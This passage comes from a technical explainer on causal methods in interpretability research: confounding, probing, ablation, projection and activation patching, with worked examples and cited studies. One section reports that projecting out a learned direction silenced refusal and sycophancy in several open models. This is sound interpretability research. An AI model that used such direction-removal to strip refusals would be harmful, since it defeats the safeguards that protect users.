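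In an invented example, we record whether a feature is on or off for each of 1,000 prompts, along with whether the prompt mentions weapons and whether the model refuses.

| Prompt | Feature | Number of prompts | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions weapons | On | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Mentions weapons | Off | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Doesn't mention weapons | On | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Doesn't mention weapons | Off | 400 | 40 | 10% |

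The model refuses 68% of prompts when the feature is on and 22% when it is off, a gap of 46 percentage points. But the feature is mostly on for prompts about weapons, which the model tends to refuse whether or not the feature is on. Each topic makes up half the prompts, so the formula gives a refusal rate of ½ × 80% + ½ × 20% = 50% with the feature set to on, and ½ × 70% + ½ × 10% = 40% with it set to off. If the topic is the only common cause, switching the feature on would raise refusals by only 10 points. The mutual information between the feature and refusal is 0.16 bits, but the information flow is 0.007 bits.

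Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. If the feature works by changing a later activation, adjusting for that activation hides the effect we want to measure. Adjusting for a common effect of two variables can make them dependent when they weren't before, as with the two coins when we adjust for whether they matched.

Now suppose the feature is on for every prompt about weapons and off for every other prompt. The second and third rows of the table are then empty, so the formula requires refusal rates that nobody has observed. The recordings are equally consistent with a model that refuses because the feature is on and a model that responds to the topic by some other route and does not use the feature.

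### Why networks lack overlap

Neural networks meet the first two conditions better than almost any other system that scientists study. The architecture and weights specify which numbers feed into which, so the causal order is known. Researchers can also record everything, so there are no hidden common causes.

But overlap fails, because all the activations are functions of the same input. Adjusting for the whole input would remove every common cause. Each input produces only one activation at a given place in the network, though, so the formula would require data on what the model does with a prompt and an activation that never occur together.

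In the adding network, the three hidden units can take 19, 28 and 10 different values, which would allow 5,320 combinations, but only 190 occur. When the first and third units are both 3, the second is always 6, so observation can't show what the output would be if the second were 15 instead. The output could be a copy of the second unit or the sum of the first and third. Both explanations fit all 1,000 possible inputs, so collecting more data can't distinguish them.

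A researcher can regain some overlap by adjusting for a summary of the prompt, such as its topic, instead of the full text, because prompts on the same topic can have different activations. But those prompts also differ in tone, length and other ways that might affect both the feature and the behaviour. A more detailed summary leaves fewer of these common causes unadjusted, but it also leaves fewer prompts to compare, and the researcher can't tell from the recordings which summary is detailed enough.

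In Lizier and Prokopenko's cellular automaton, a cell's next state depends on three cells. When they allowed for the possibility that it depended on five, their recording didn't contain all the combinations of cell states they needed, so they had to use their knowledge of the automaton's rule. Runge (2016), in *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems*, notes that causal effects can partly be worked out from time series that do cover all the states a system can reach.

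Missing combinations also matter for explanations of how a network works. The discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* concerns an explanation that holds on a restricted set of inputs but fails on (0, 1) and (1, 0). The explanation may merely fail to generalise, or it may have been wrong about the mechanism even for the inputs where it gave the right outputs.

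### Ignoring an arrow and cutting it

Janzing and colleagues prove a theorem that shows how much observation misses when causes are correlated. Let Z be all the direct causes of Y other than X, and let p_cut again be the distribution after the arrow from X to Y is cut. Then

strength(X → Y) = I(X; Y | Z) + KL(p(y | z) ‖ p_cut(y | z))

where the second term is an average over the values of Z. The proof begins by splitting a ratio in two:

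p(y | x, z) / p_cut(y | z) = [p(y | x, z) / p(y | z)] × [p(y | z) / p_cut(y | z)]

If we take the logarithm of each part and average over the observed distribution, the left side becomes causal strength and the right side becomes the two terms.

Janzing and colleagues interpret the first term as the loss from ignoring the arrow and the second as the further change from cutting it, which alters the relationship between Y and Z.

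If X and Z are independent, the second term is zero. The observed p(y | z) averages p(y | x, z) over p(x | z), and p_cut(y | z) averages it over p(x). Independence makes p(x | z) equal to p(x), so the two averages are the same.

Suppose Y copies X, and X and Z are fair bits that agree a certain proportion of the time. The last three columns are in bits.

| How often X and Z agree | Conditional mutual information | Second term | Causal strength |
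|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Because the second term is never negative, a positive conditional mutual information is evidence that X influences Y, but a value of zero isn't evidence that it doesn't. This holds only if Z includes all the other direct causes of Y, since an omitted cause may make the conditional mutual information positive.

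If X and Z agree on 99% of prompts, we could in principle also estimate the second term from recordings, because the prompts where they differ show which one Y follows. But only about 10 of 1,000 prompts would differ, compared with 500 if X and Z were independent. If X and Z always agreed, no prompts would differ, however many we collected.

### Choosing the prompts

Researchers can't make a network's activations independent just by observing it, but they can choose its inputs. To learn whether a model responds to harmful intent or to the mention of weapons, they need both harmful and harmless prompts that mention weapons, and both kinds that don't. With equal numbers in all four groups, neither property predicts the other. To learn whether a model recognises tests, they need to write both test prompts and ordinary prompts in each format.

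Balancing the prompts is much more useful than just collecting more of them. If nearly all the harmful prompts mention weapons, we may learn less from 100,000 of them than from a few hundred balanced ones. The prompts also have to be balanced for other features that could plausibly explain the result. In a set balanced only for weapons, the harmful requests may still be shorter or ruder than the harmless ones.

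Balanced prompts can show which property of the input affects the model's behaviour and whether a feature follows that property or a competing one, but not that the behaviour depends on the feature. The property could affect the feature and the behaviour by separate routes, with the activations along both routes computed from the same prompt.

Chaves, Luft and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities*, derive a result that can connect the feature to the behaviour, but only under a strong assumption. Their example is a drug trial. Z is the treatment that doctors assign at random, X is the treatment the patient actually takes, and Y is the response. Unrecorded factors may affect both X and Y. If Z affects Y only through X, then

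strength(X → Y) ≥ I(Z; Y)

To apply this to a language model, we could let Z be a randomly chosen property of the prompt, X a feature and Y the model's answer. But a prompt affects the answer through many activations, so Z would rarely affect Y only through X. Suppose the property has two equally likely values, and the answer copies it by another route and ignores the feature. Then I(Z; Y) would be 1 bit, although the feature's causal strength would be 0. We can safely assume that Z affects Y only through X if X is the whole residual stream at some layer, at every token position, but then we learn only that the layer as a whole matters.

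Chaves and colleagues' results also provide a partial check on the assumption that Z affects Y only through X. If it holds, the information that X and Y together carry about Z can't exceed the entropy of X. Any excess is a lower bound on the strength of Z's influence by other routes. Suppose the property (Z) has four equally likely values, and the answer (Y) always reveals which one the prompt had. The answer then carries 2 bits about the property, but an on-off feature (X) has at most 1 bit of entropy, so at least 1 bit of influence must bypass the feature. The check is weak for properties with only two values, because they have at most 1 bit of entropy, and a feature that is on half the time has that much too, so there can be no excess.

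### When transfer entropy matches information flow

Transfer entropy can equal information flow under conditions much like those above. Lizier and Prokopenko give three, for the version of transfer entropy that also conditions on the destination's other causes:

- The history includes exactly those past values of the destination that directly affect its next value.
- Every combination of the source and the other causes occurs.
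- The source has the same distribution whether we observe the values of the other causes or set them.

The third condition holds, for instance, when the source is statistically independent of the other causes and they have no effect on it.

Under rule 54 of the cellular automaton, only the last of a cell's own past states affects its next state, so the correct history length is one step. Transfer entropy averaged 0.193 bits with a 16-step history and 0.521 bits with a one-step history, which almost matched the information flow of 0.523 bits. The small remaining difference arises because neighbouring cells are slightly correlated. The source shared 0.01 bits of information with the other causes under rule 54, 0.03 under rule 110 and 0.13 under rule 18, so the third condition is further from holding under rules 110 and 18.

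This method also gives the right answer for the two systems that produced identical recordings. When Y copies X's last value, none of Y's own past values is a direct cause, so we condition on nothing and get 1 bit. When Y repeats its own value from two steps earlier, we condition on that value and get 0. But we need to know the connections to choose which past values to condition on, so the method can measure influence along known connections but can't discover them.

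Transfer entropy can still fail to reveal a cause if some combinations of conditions are missing from the data. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only if there is flammable material nearby. Transfer entropy can't reveal that short circuits cause fires unless the data include a short circuit near such material with no other cause of fire present.

### Randomised prompts and recorded responses

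Probing studies may predict a property of the prompt, which comes before the activations, such as whether it is a test, or a property of the response, which comes after them, such as whether the model refused. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, show that this difference determines which causal conclusions are justified. They wrote about brain recordings, but they say the rules apply to any encoding or decoding model trained on experimental data.

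They also distinguish encoding analyses, which test whether a feature varies with the property, from decoding analyses, which test whether the feature helps to predict the property when all the other recorded features are available. The table gives the conclusions for a stimulus property that the experimenter assigns at random and for a response that comes after the activity.

| Varies with the property? | Helps to predict it, given the other features? | Randomised stimulus | Response |
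|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | An effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Not tested | No | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | An effect, direct or indirect | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Only an indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Context, not an effect | Context, not a cause |
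| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

"Direct" is relative to the features in the recording. An effect counts as indirect if it passes through another recorded feature.

We can't read a probe's weights as a list of the features that a property affects, because some features only provide "context" for others. Suppose one direction in an activation equals harmfulness plus formality, and another equals formality alone. A probe can recover harmfulness exactly by subtracting the second from the first, so both directions get equally large weights. But harmfulness has no effect on the second direction, which only helps the probe remove formality from the first. The weights can also leave out a feature that is affected. If the prompt affects one feature and that feature affects a second, the second may add nothing to the probe's predictions, even though the prompt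 affects it.

Weichwald and colleagues tried the rules on EEG recordings from 18 people, who were told at some times to rest and at others to plan a reaching movement. An encoding analysis alone could show which brain rhythms the instruction affected. Adding a decoding analysis let them separate some direct effects from indirect ones. They concluded that the instruction directly affected rhythms over sensorimotor or visual areas, or both, and affected some higher areas only through other brain activity.

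The rule about randomised stimuli applies to language models. Suppose we randomly choose whether to write each prompt as a test. If a probe on the whole activation can distinguish new tests from new ordinary prompts, then something about writing a prompt as a test changes the activation. We can't conclude this if the tests come from a benchmark and the ordinary prompts from chat logs, because nothing was randomised and the two collections may differ in many ways. Even with randomisation, the effect may come from wording that always accompanies tests. The result also doesn't show how the activation affects the answer.

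That second step falls under the weaker rules for responses. If a feature differs between prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, the feature might cause refusal, or an earlier activation might affect both. Weichwald and colleagues allow for hidden common causes in the brain. In a network, researchers can rule these out by recording everything, which might seem to make the rules for responses as strong as those for stimuli.

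But the rules also assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the causal graph requires it. Deterministic networks can violate this assumption. In the adding network, the second unit varies with the output but adds nothing once the first and third units are known. By the table's rules, it is not a direct cause of the output, although it is the only one. The negative conclusions about stimuli also depend on faithfulness. If two properties of a prompt affect a feature only through their exclusive OR, the feature won't vary with either property alone.

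### Information flow and pruning

Observation might still be a useful guide even where it guarantees nothing. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* by measuring the information on each connection of a small network and comparing these measurements with the effects of removing connections one at a time. They hope that similar measurements could eventually guide treatments that stimulate the brain, where trying every possible target is infeasible.

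Venkatesh and colleagues chose tasks in which a network predicts a label but may also learn an unwanted association. In one, a network predicted from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They selected the data so that two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women had high incomes. They then measured how much information each part of the network carried about income and about sex.

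Their measure, also called information flow, differs from Ay and Polani's. It is the largest conditional mutual information between a unit and the property, across all possible choices of other units in the same layer to condition on. Taking the largest value lets the measure detect information that units carry only jointly, as in exclusive OR. To get a value for each connection, they multiplied the unit's value by the size of the connection's weight.

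Venkatesh and colleagues show with two counterexamples that the measure needn't predict the effect of pruning. A unit may carry a lot of information about sex but have outgoing weights of zero, like the idle units in the adding network. A unit may also carry no information about sex but act as a gate that determines whether another unit's information gets through. Removing the gate would change how the output depends on sex.

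They trained 100 networks for each setting. The table shows the correlation between the information on a connection and the change after its removal. For information about the label, the change is in accuracy, and for information about the unwanted property, it is in how well the output reveals that property. A negative correlation means that removing connections with more information caused larger drops.

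| Network | Label, first connections | Label, last connections | Unwanted property, first connections | Unwanted property, last connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 1 hidden layer | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Census data, 1 hidden layer | −0.77 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Census data, 2 hidden layers | −0.57 | −0.04 | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits, 5 hidden layers | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

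The measure worked fairly well for early connections in the smallest networks, where a correlation of −0.77 accounts for about 59% of the variation in the effect of pruning. It worked less well for the last connections, possibly because the networks had two output units for one yes-or-no answer, so cutting a connection to one unit left the other intact. In the digit network, the strongest correlation at any layer was −0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing a single connection makes little difference in a network of that size.

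The measure also helped in choosing which parts of the network to weaken. On the artificial data, gradually weakening the parts that carried the most information about the unwanted property, relative to their information about the label, reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by only about 2. On the census data, the same approach gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than weakening parts at random.

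These results support using information to decide which interventions to try first, at least in very small networks. They are weaker evidence that observation alone can predict an intervention's effect, because the measure for each connection includes its weight, which is part of the mechanism. A connection with a larger weight has more influence on the next unit whatever information it carries, so some of the correlation may come from the weights.

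### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, tested whether observation could predict how a model would behave on a new kind of input. They found that attention patterns in small transformers could predict this, and argued that intervention isn't the only basis for explaining a model's behaviour. The full-length follow-up, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), gives the details.

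Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string to accept was properly nested, such as "(())", and every string to reject had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. To find out which rule each model had learned, the researchers tested it on 1,000 strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested. A model that counts accepts these strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them.

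Li and colleagues tried to predict each model's rule from how it processed familiar strings. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened, which violates the nesting rule, from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings, but only 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head. Two-layer models seldom learned to count anyway, but the researchers found that attention patterns improved predictions over those based on training settings alone.

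They then intervened by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This made models worse at rejecting badly nested strings if they had heads that consistently attended to the positions that broke the rule. It made models better at rejecting them if they had heads that switched between the two kinds of position, depending on whether the last position in the string broke the rule. The switching heads were much more common, and their presence predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though they made it follow the rule less well. Removing heads one at a time gave the same pattern.

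Across the 270 models, the presence of a head was a good sign that the model had learned the rule, but removing the head often had the opposite effect from what one would predict if it were part of the mechanism. A plausible explanation is that whatever leads a model to learn nesting during training also tends to produce these heads. Li and colleagues suggest that the switching heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

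The intervention could also mislead, because its effect depended on which strings were tested. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested the heads only on familiar strings would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. Some models had a head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". Of these models, 76% applied the grammatically correct rule to unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of the models that applied this rule had such a head. Removing these heads had essentially no effect on the models' behaviour on the unfamiliar sentences. In both studies, Li and colleagues knew in advance which rules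 a model might learn, and they had many comparable models in which to find the association. A developer who wants to predict how a single large model will behave usually has neither this knowledge nor a set of comparable models.

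## How do interventions on a trained model test use, and when do they mislead?

A developer with only one model to study can still change its activations and see how this affects its behaviour. Methods for doing this differ in what they substitute for the original activation. Let a be a component's activation on the current prompt, a′ its activation on another prompt, and d a direction of length 1, so that the reading of a along d is a·d.

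| Procedure | What later layers receive instead of a |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average of a over many prompts |
| Resample ablation | a′ from a randomly chosen prompt |
| Projection | a − (a·d)d, which has a reading of 0 along d |
| Patching | a′ from a prompt chosen for the comparison |
| Patching along a direction | a + (a′·d − a·d)d |
| Steering | a + αd, for a strength α that the experimenter chooses |

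Patching is also called an interchange intervention, especially when researchers use it to test whether part of an activation plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm.

Resample ablation performs the cut in Janzing and colleagues' causal strength, applied to every arrow that leaves the component. For each prompt u, we run the model with many replacement values, average the resulting output distributions, and measure how far this average is from the normal output:

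strength = average over u of KL(p(y | u) ‖ Σ_a′ p(a′) p(y | u, do(a′)))

We have to average the distributions before taking the divergence. If we instead compare each altered run with the original and then average, the result is at least as large and can be infinite. We can also use the same runs to compute Ay and Polani's information flow, which here is the number of bits the output carries about the value we inserted.

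Zero ablation, mean ablation and projection each test a single fixed value, so the result depends on how that value affects the output. Steering with a large α tests potential influence. The experimenter can search for the change that moves the output most, as with channel capacity, but a large α can push the activation to values that no prompt produces.

Causal scrubbing, which Barez and colleagues list among the main ways to validate an explanation, uses resampling differently. The researcher replaces each activation with one from another input that her explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same.

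### When two components do the same job

Suppose two components, X and Z, both copy the same fair coin toss, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1 (Y = X OR Z).

| Intervention | What happens to Y | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Set X to 0 | Nothing, because Z still supplies the toss | 0 |
| Resample X | Y becomes random when the toss is 0 | 0.5 |
| Resample X and Z from the same other toss | Y becomes a fresh fair coin | 1 |
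| Resample X and Z from two separate tosses | Y is 1 three-quarters of the time, whatever the original toss | 1.21 |

When we resample only X and the original toss is 0, the probability of the original output falls from 1 to 1/2, which counts as 1 bit. When the toss is 1, Z keeps Y at 1, so the change is 0 bits and the average over the two tosses is 0.5 bits. When we resample both X and Z from separate tosses, the probability of the original output falls to 1/4 (2 bits) if the original toss was 0 and to 3/4 (0.42 bits) if it was 1, for an average of 1.21 bits.

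Zeroing X therefore misses the output's dependence on it. Resampling detects the dependence because it sometimes sets X to 1 while Z is 0, a combination that never occurs normally. But resampling can also miss dependence when there is redundancy. In the earlier example where a receiver takes the majority of three copies, resampling any one copy has no effect.

Mean ablation gives no definite answer here because it sets X to its average, 0.5, a value X never takes. A network that checks whether X + Z reaches a cut-off computes OR correctly on every normal input with a cut-off of either 0.4 or 0.6. The ablation makes Y always 1 if the cut-off is 0.4 but changes nothing if it is 0.6.

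Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem of redundancy to the counterfactual theory of causation, which defines causation by whether the effect would still have happened without the cause. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it, its breaking doesn't depend on either throw alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case called preemption, the second cause produces the effect only if the first is missing.

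Language models show preemption. Researchers have found backup heads, which are attention heads that start doing a task when other heads are ablated. Mueller expects ordinary ablation to find the first component but not its backup. This is only true if the backup is imperfect, because with a perfect backup, ablating the first component wouldn't change the output either. The evidence for overdetermination is weaker. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that components with similar effects usually each contribute something to the output, so ablating one should have at least a small effect.

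Mueller recommends both ablating a component when it is active and activating it when it isn't. In the OR example, setting X to 1 when the toss is 0 changes Y, although setting X to 0 never does. Researchers can also ablate components in groups.

A component can also matter to a later component without having a measurable effect on the output. Mueller studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. A previous analysis had found a feature that promotes the next number, but not what produced it, because the method kept only components that affected the output. Mueller instead measured effects on that feature and found earlier features that detected individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

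### Deleting a direction

To test whether a model relies on the property a probe reads, researchers often project out the probe's direction and check whether the model does worse at its task. *Refit the Probe* argues that the projection usually leaves the property in place. Suppose an activation stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Projecting out its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y just as well from the second copy. If later layers read the first copy, the model fails even though the information is still there. The model can also rely on y and be unaffected, because later layers read the second copy.

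The paper tested this on small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After the projection, newly trained probes recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. The paper then used the method from amnesic probing, which repeats the projection until linear probes fail, with a limit of 100 directions. For the odd-or-even task and another that involves combining a series of rearrangements, deleting one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Deleting the larger set eliminated 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 3.9% for equally many random directions.

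So the small effects of single projections were poor evidence that the networks didn't need the property. The large effects are better evidence that they did, but random directions are only a partial control, because directions that carry one important property may carry others too. On a third task, tracking the depth of nested brackets, deleting 100 random directions out of 128 reduced performance by 31% to 64%. In one run on the odd-or-even task, deleting 23 directions left linear probes near chance, yet the network still did the task perfectly well. It may have encoded the answer nonlinearly or computed it another way.

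Ablating a single direction can still have a large and specific effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction to a language model's derailed responses. Ablating it reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 in a second test with a direction fitted on other items. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed responses in the two tests, although it changed the text of most responses. The random ablation therefore altered the model's computation with little effect on derailment.

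### Detecting, steering and silencing

In April 2026, an independent researcher tested whether the same direction could detect a behaviour, steer a model away from it, and suppress it when projected out. The behaviours were refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researcher obtained each direction both by taking the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour and by training a logistic probe.

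In one study of four model families, every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and stronger steering steadily reduced that behaviour. Projection was much less reliable.

| Model and behaviour | Projecting out the difference in means | Projecting out the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Silenced it | Silenced it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Increased it by 3 percentage points | Silenced it |
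| Llama 3, sycophancy | Silenced it | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

This breakdown includes only three model families. Its AUROC for the difference in means in Mistral is 0.49, which is no better than guessing and contradicts the claim that every direction detected its behaviour.

The researcher attributes the failures to confounding. The prompts a model refuses may also be more formal or longer than those it answers, so the difference in means points partly towards formality or length. Suppose refusal depends on a coordinate c, and another coordinate f records formality but doesn't affect refusal. If refused prompts average 1 higher on c and 3 higher on f, the difference in means points along (1, 3). Steering along this direction works because every step also changes c a little. Projecting the direction out replaces c with 0.9c − 0.3f. For an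 informal harmful request with c = 1 and f = 0, this only lowers c to 0.9, so the model still refuses.

But for a harmful request with c = 1 and f = 3, the result is 0. In this example, the projection fails only on prompts that don't share the confound, so the explanation can hold only if the test prompts, or the tokens the model generates in response, differ in this way from the prompts used to find the direction.

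To check for confounding, the researcher removed the main direction of variation within each class and computed the difference in means again. In Mistral, the new direction was nearly perpendicular to the old one, with a cosine of 0.12 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In Gemma, the cosine was 0.54, and projecting out the new direction reduced refusals by 17 percentage points, whereas projecting out the old one had increased them by 3. In Llama, the cosine was at least 0.92 for both behaviours, which suggests little confounding.

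The researcher proposed using the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the corrected one otherwise. A working direction existed in 17 of the 22 cases, and the rule found one in all 17 and flagged the other five. However, the researcher chose the threshold using the same data and doubts that it will transfer to other behaviours. The researcher also notes that the study covers only two behaviours and linear directions, and that later layers may restore what a projection removes.

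The researcher tests whether a model uses a direction by projecting it out and checking whether that silences the behaviour. If it does, the direction matters, but a failure is much harder to interpret. In Llama 3, projecting out the difference in means silenced sycophancy, while projecting out the probe's direction at the same layer had no effect. Someone who tried only the probe's direction could have wrongly concluded that the model used no feature for sycophancy at that layer.

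Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also found that detection and steering work best along different directions. They tested a range of directions between a probe-like one and the difference in means, while keeping the side effects of steering constant. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts were matched, as we would expect if part of the difference in means came from other differences between the texts.

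### Incomplete and unselective edits

Harding's ideal intervention changes the information about one property and leaves everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how close existing methods come to this ideal. They edited BERT's activations as it predicted the missing verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [gap] the door". The verb should agree with "boy", so the edits targeted whether the subject was singular or plural. They then used separate probes to predict whether each noun was singular or plural from the edited activations.

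Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's prediction about the subject and the intended one. If the edit switches singular to plural, the intended prediction is certainty that the subject is plural. If it removes the information, the intended prediction is 50-50. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's prediction about the other noun. Both are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and reliability combines them:

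reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The table gives each method's results in BERT's last layer at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, switches the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, switches the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, switches the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
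| PGD | Nonlinear, switches the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the information | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the information | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, the repeated projection from amnesic probing, but pushes the activation to the other side of each probe's boundary. At most settings, this reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb form from 98.6% to almost zero. If the edit had only damaged the activation, accuracy would more likely have fallen to about chance. Choosing the wrong form almost every time is the mistake we would expect if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

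The low completeness of the removal methods may be partly due to how Canby and colleagues measured it. Every English subject in their data was singular or plural, so the probes were never trained on activations without number information, and their predictions on such activations may not be meaningful. The study also measured selectivity on only one other property, so an edit could score well and still disturb many others. The most reliable methods were the nonlinear ones in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

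Edits can disturb other properties because features overlap. If two features have a cosine of 0.2, steering along one with a strength of 10 also changes the reading along the other by 2. A model that represents more features than its activations have dimensions can't avoid some overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves an upper bound on how far the output can differ from that of an ideal, isolated intervention. The part of the bound due to the intervention grows with the square of the steering strength and with the average squared cosine between features.

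They then tried to reduce the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features. They trained its 65,536 features to be closer to perpendicular, inserted it halfway through the language model Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. When they swapped the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in an arithmetic problem, the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624. They report that interventions became more isolated as they penalised overlap more strongly, while accuracy on mathematics problems stayed about the same. But these interventions test the fine-tuned model, so they don't establish which features the original model used.

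### Patching part of an activation

Patching takes its values from real prompts, so patching an entire layer avoids unnatural activations. Patching only part of an activation, however, can produce combinations that no prompt does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how these combinations can make an unused direction look like the one the model relies on.

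*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes a small example from that work. A network stores its input x as the activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it, and the second is dormant because it could change the output but is always 0.

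Suppose the current input is 3 and we patch from an input of 5. The activations are (3, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 5). If we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the activation becomes (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The third unit hasn't changed. The output changed because patching along this direction turned the difference in the disconnected unit into activity in the dormant one. The direction seems to carry x because the result matches the output for an input of 5. Patching the first two units completely gives (5, 0, 3), and the output stays at 3.

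Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching in values along it from another prompt makes the output follow that prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that in a layer earlier work had found to contribute very little, patching along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

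Alternatively, the layer may contain two real pathways that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their analysis implies that such pairs would exist in almost every layer of a certain kind that lies between two communicating components. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the word "illusion" and argued that such effects can reveal causal structure that is latent in the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reply as also arguing that an explanation found this way can still be useful if it lets people predict and control the model.

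Both sides can be right because they are asking different questions. A dormant pathway shows what the weights can do, which matters to someone who wants to edit the model. But it isn't evidence of use if use means an effect within the feature's normal range. In the small example, the second unit's normal range contains only 0.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose patching the whole activation at the same place as a standard of comparison, because it transfers everything the other prompt produces there and involves no training. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the rate at which the output changes with each number in the activation. For small changes,

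effect of patching everything = w·Δ

effect of patching along d = (w·d)(Δ·d)

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to the effect of patching everything. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together have a negative effect. Suppose the prompt changes only the first of two coordinates, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output depends equally on both, so w = (1, 1). Patching everything has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate. Patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207.

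A method that rewards larger effects will favor such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. With the usual training objective, patching along the learned direction had a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. When they trained the direction to match the effect of changing the prompt, the two effects typically differed by no more than 3%.

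They also tested 18,221 places inside six small models. At 16,489 of them, patching along the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching everything. At 4,300, it changed the output even though patching everything had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the same layer. The median of these effects was 4% of the effect of changing the prompt, but some were much larger. Limiting the size of the edit wouldn't prevent them, because patching along a direction never moves the activation further than patching everything does.

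A larger effect than patching everything doesn't prove that a patch works through a dormant pathway, however. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that they considered faithful to the model's computation, after checking it with other experiments. Patching it reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole activation. A null result from patching everything doesn't rule out use either. In the OR example, patching a 0 into X when the toss is 1 changes nothing. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly allow for this by also patching one other region, but they could still miss effects that appear only when three or more regions are patched together.

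### Incompatible explanations with perfect scores

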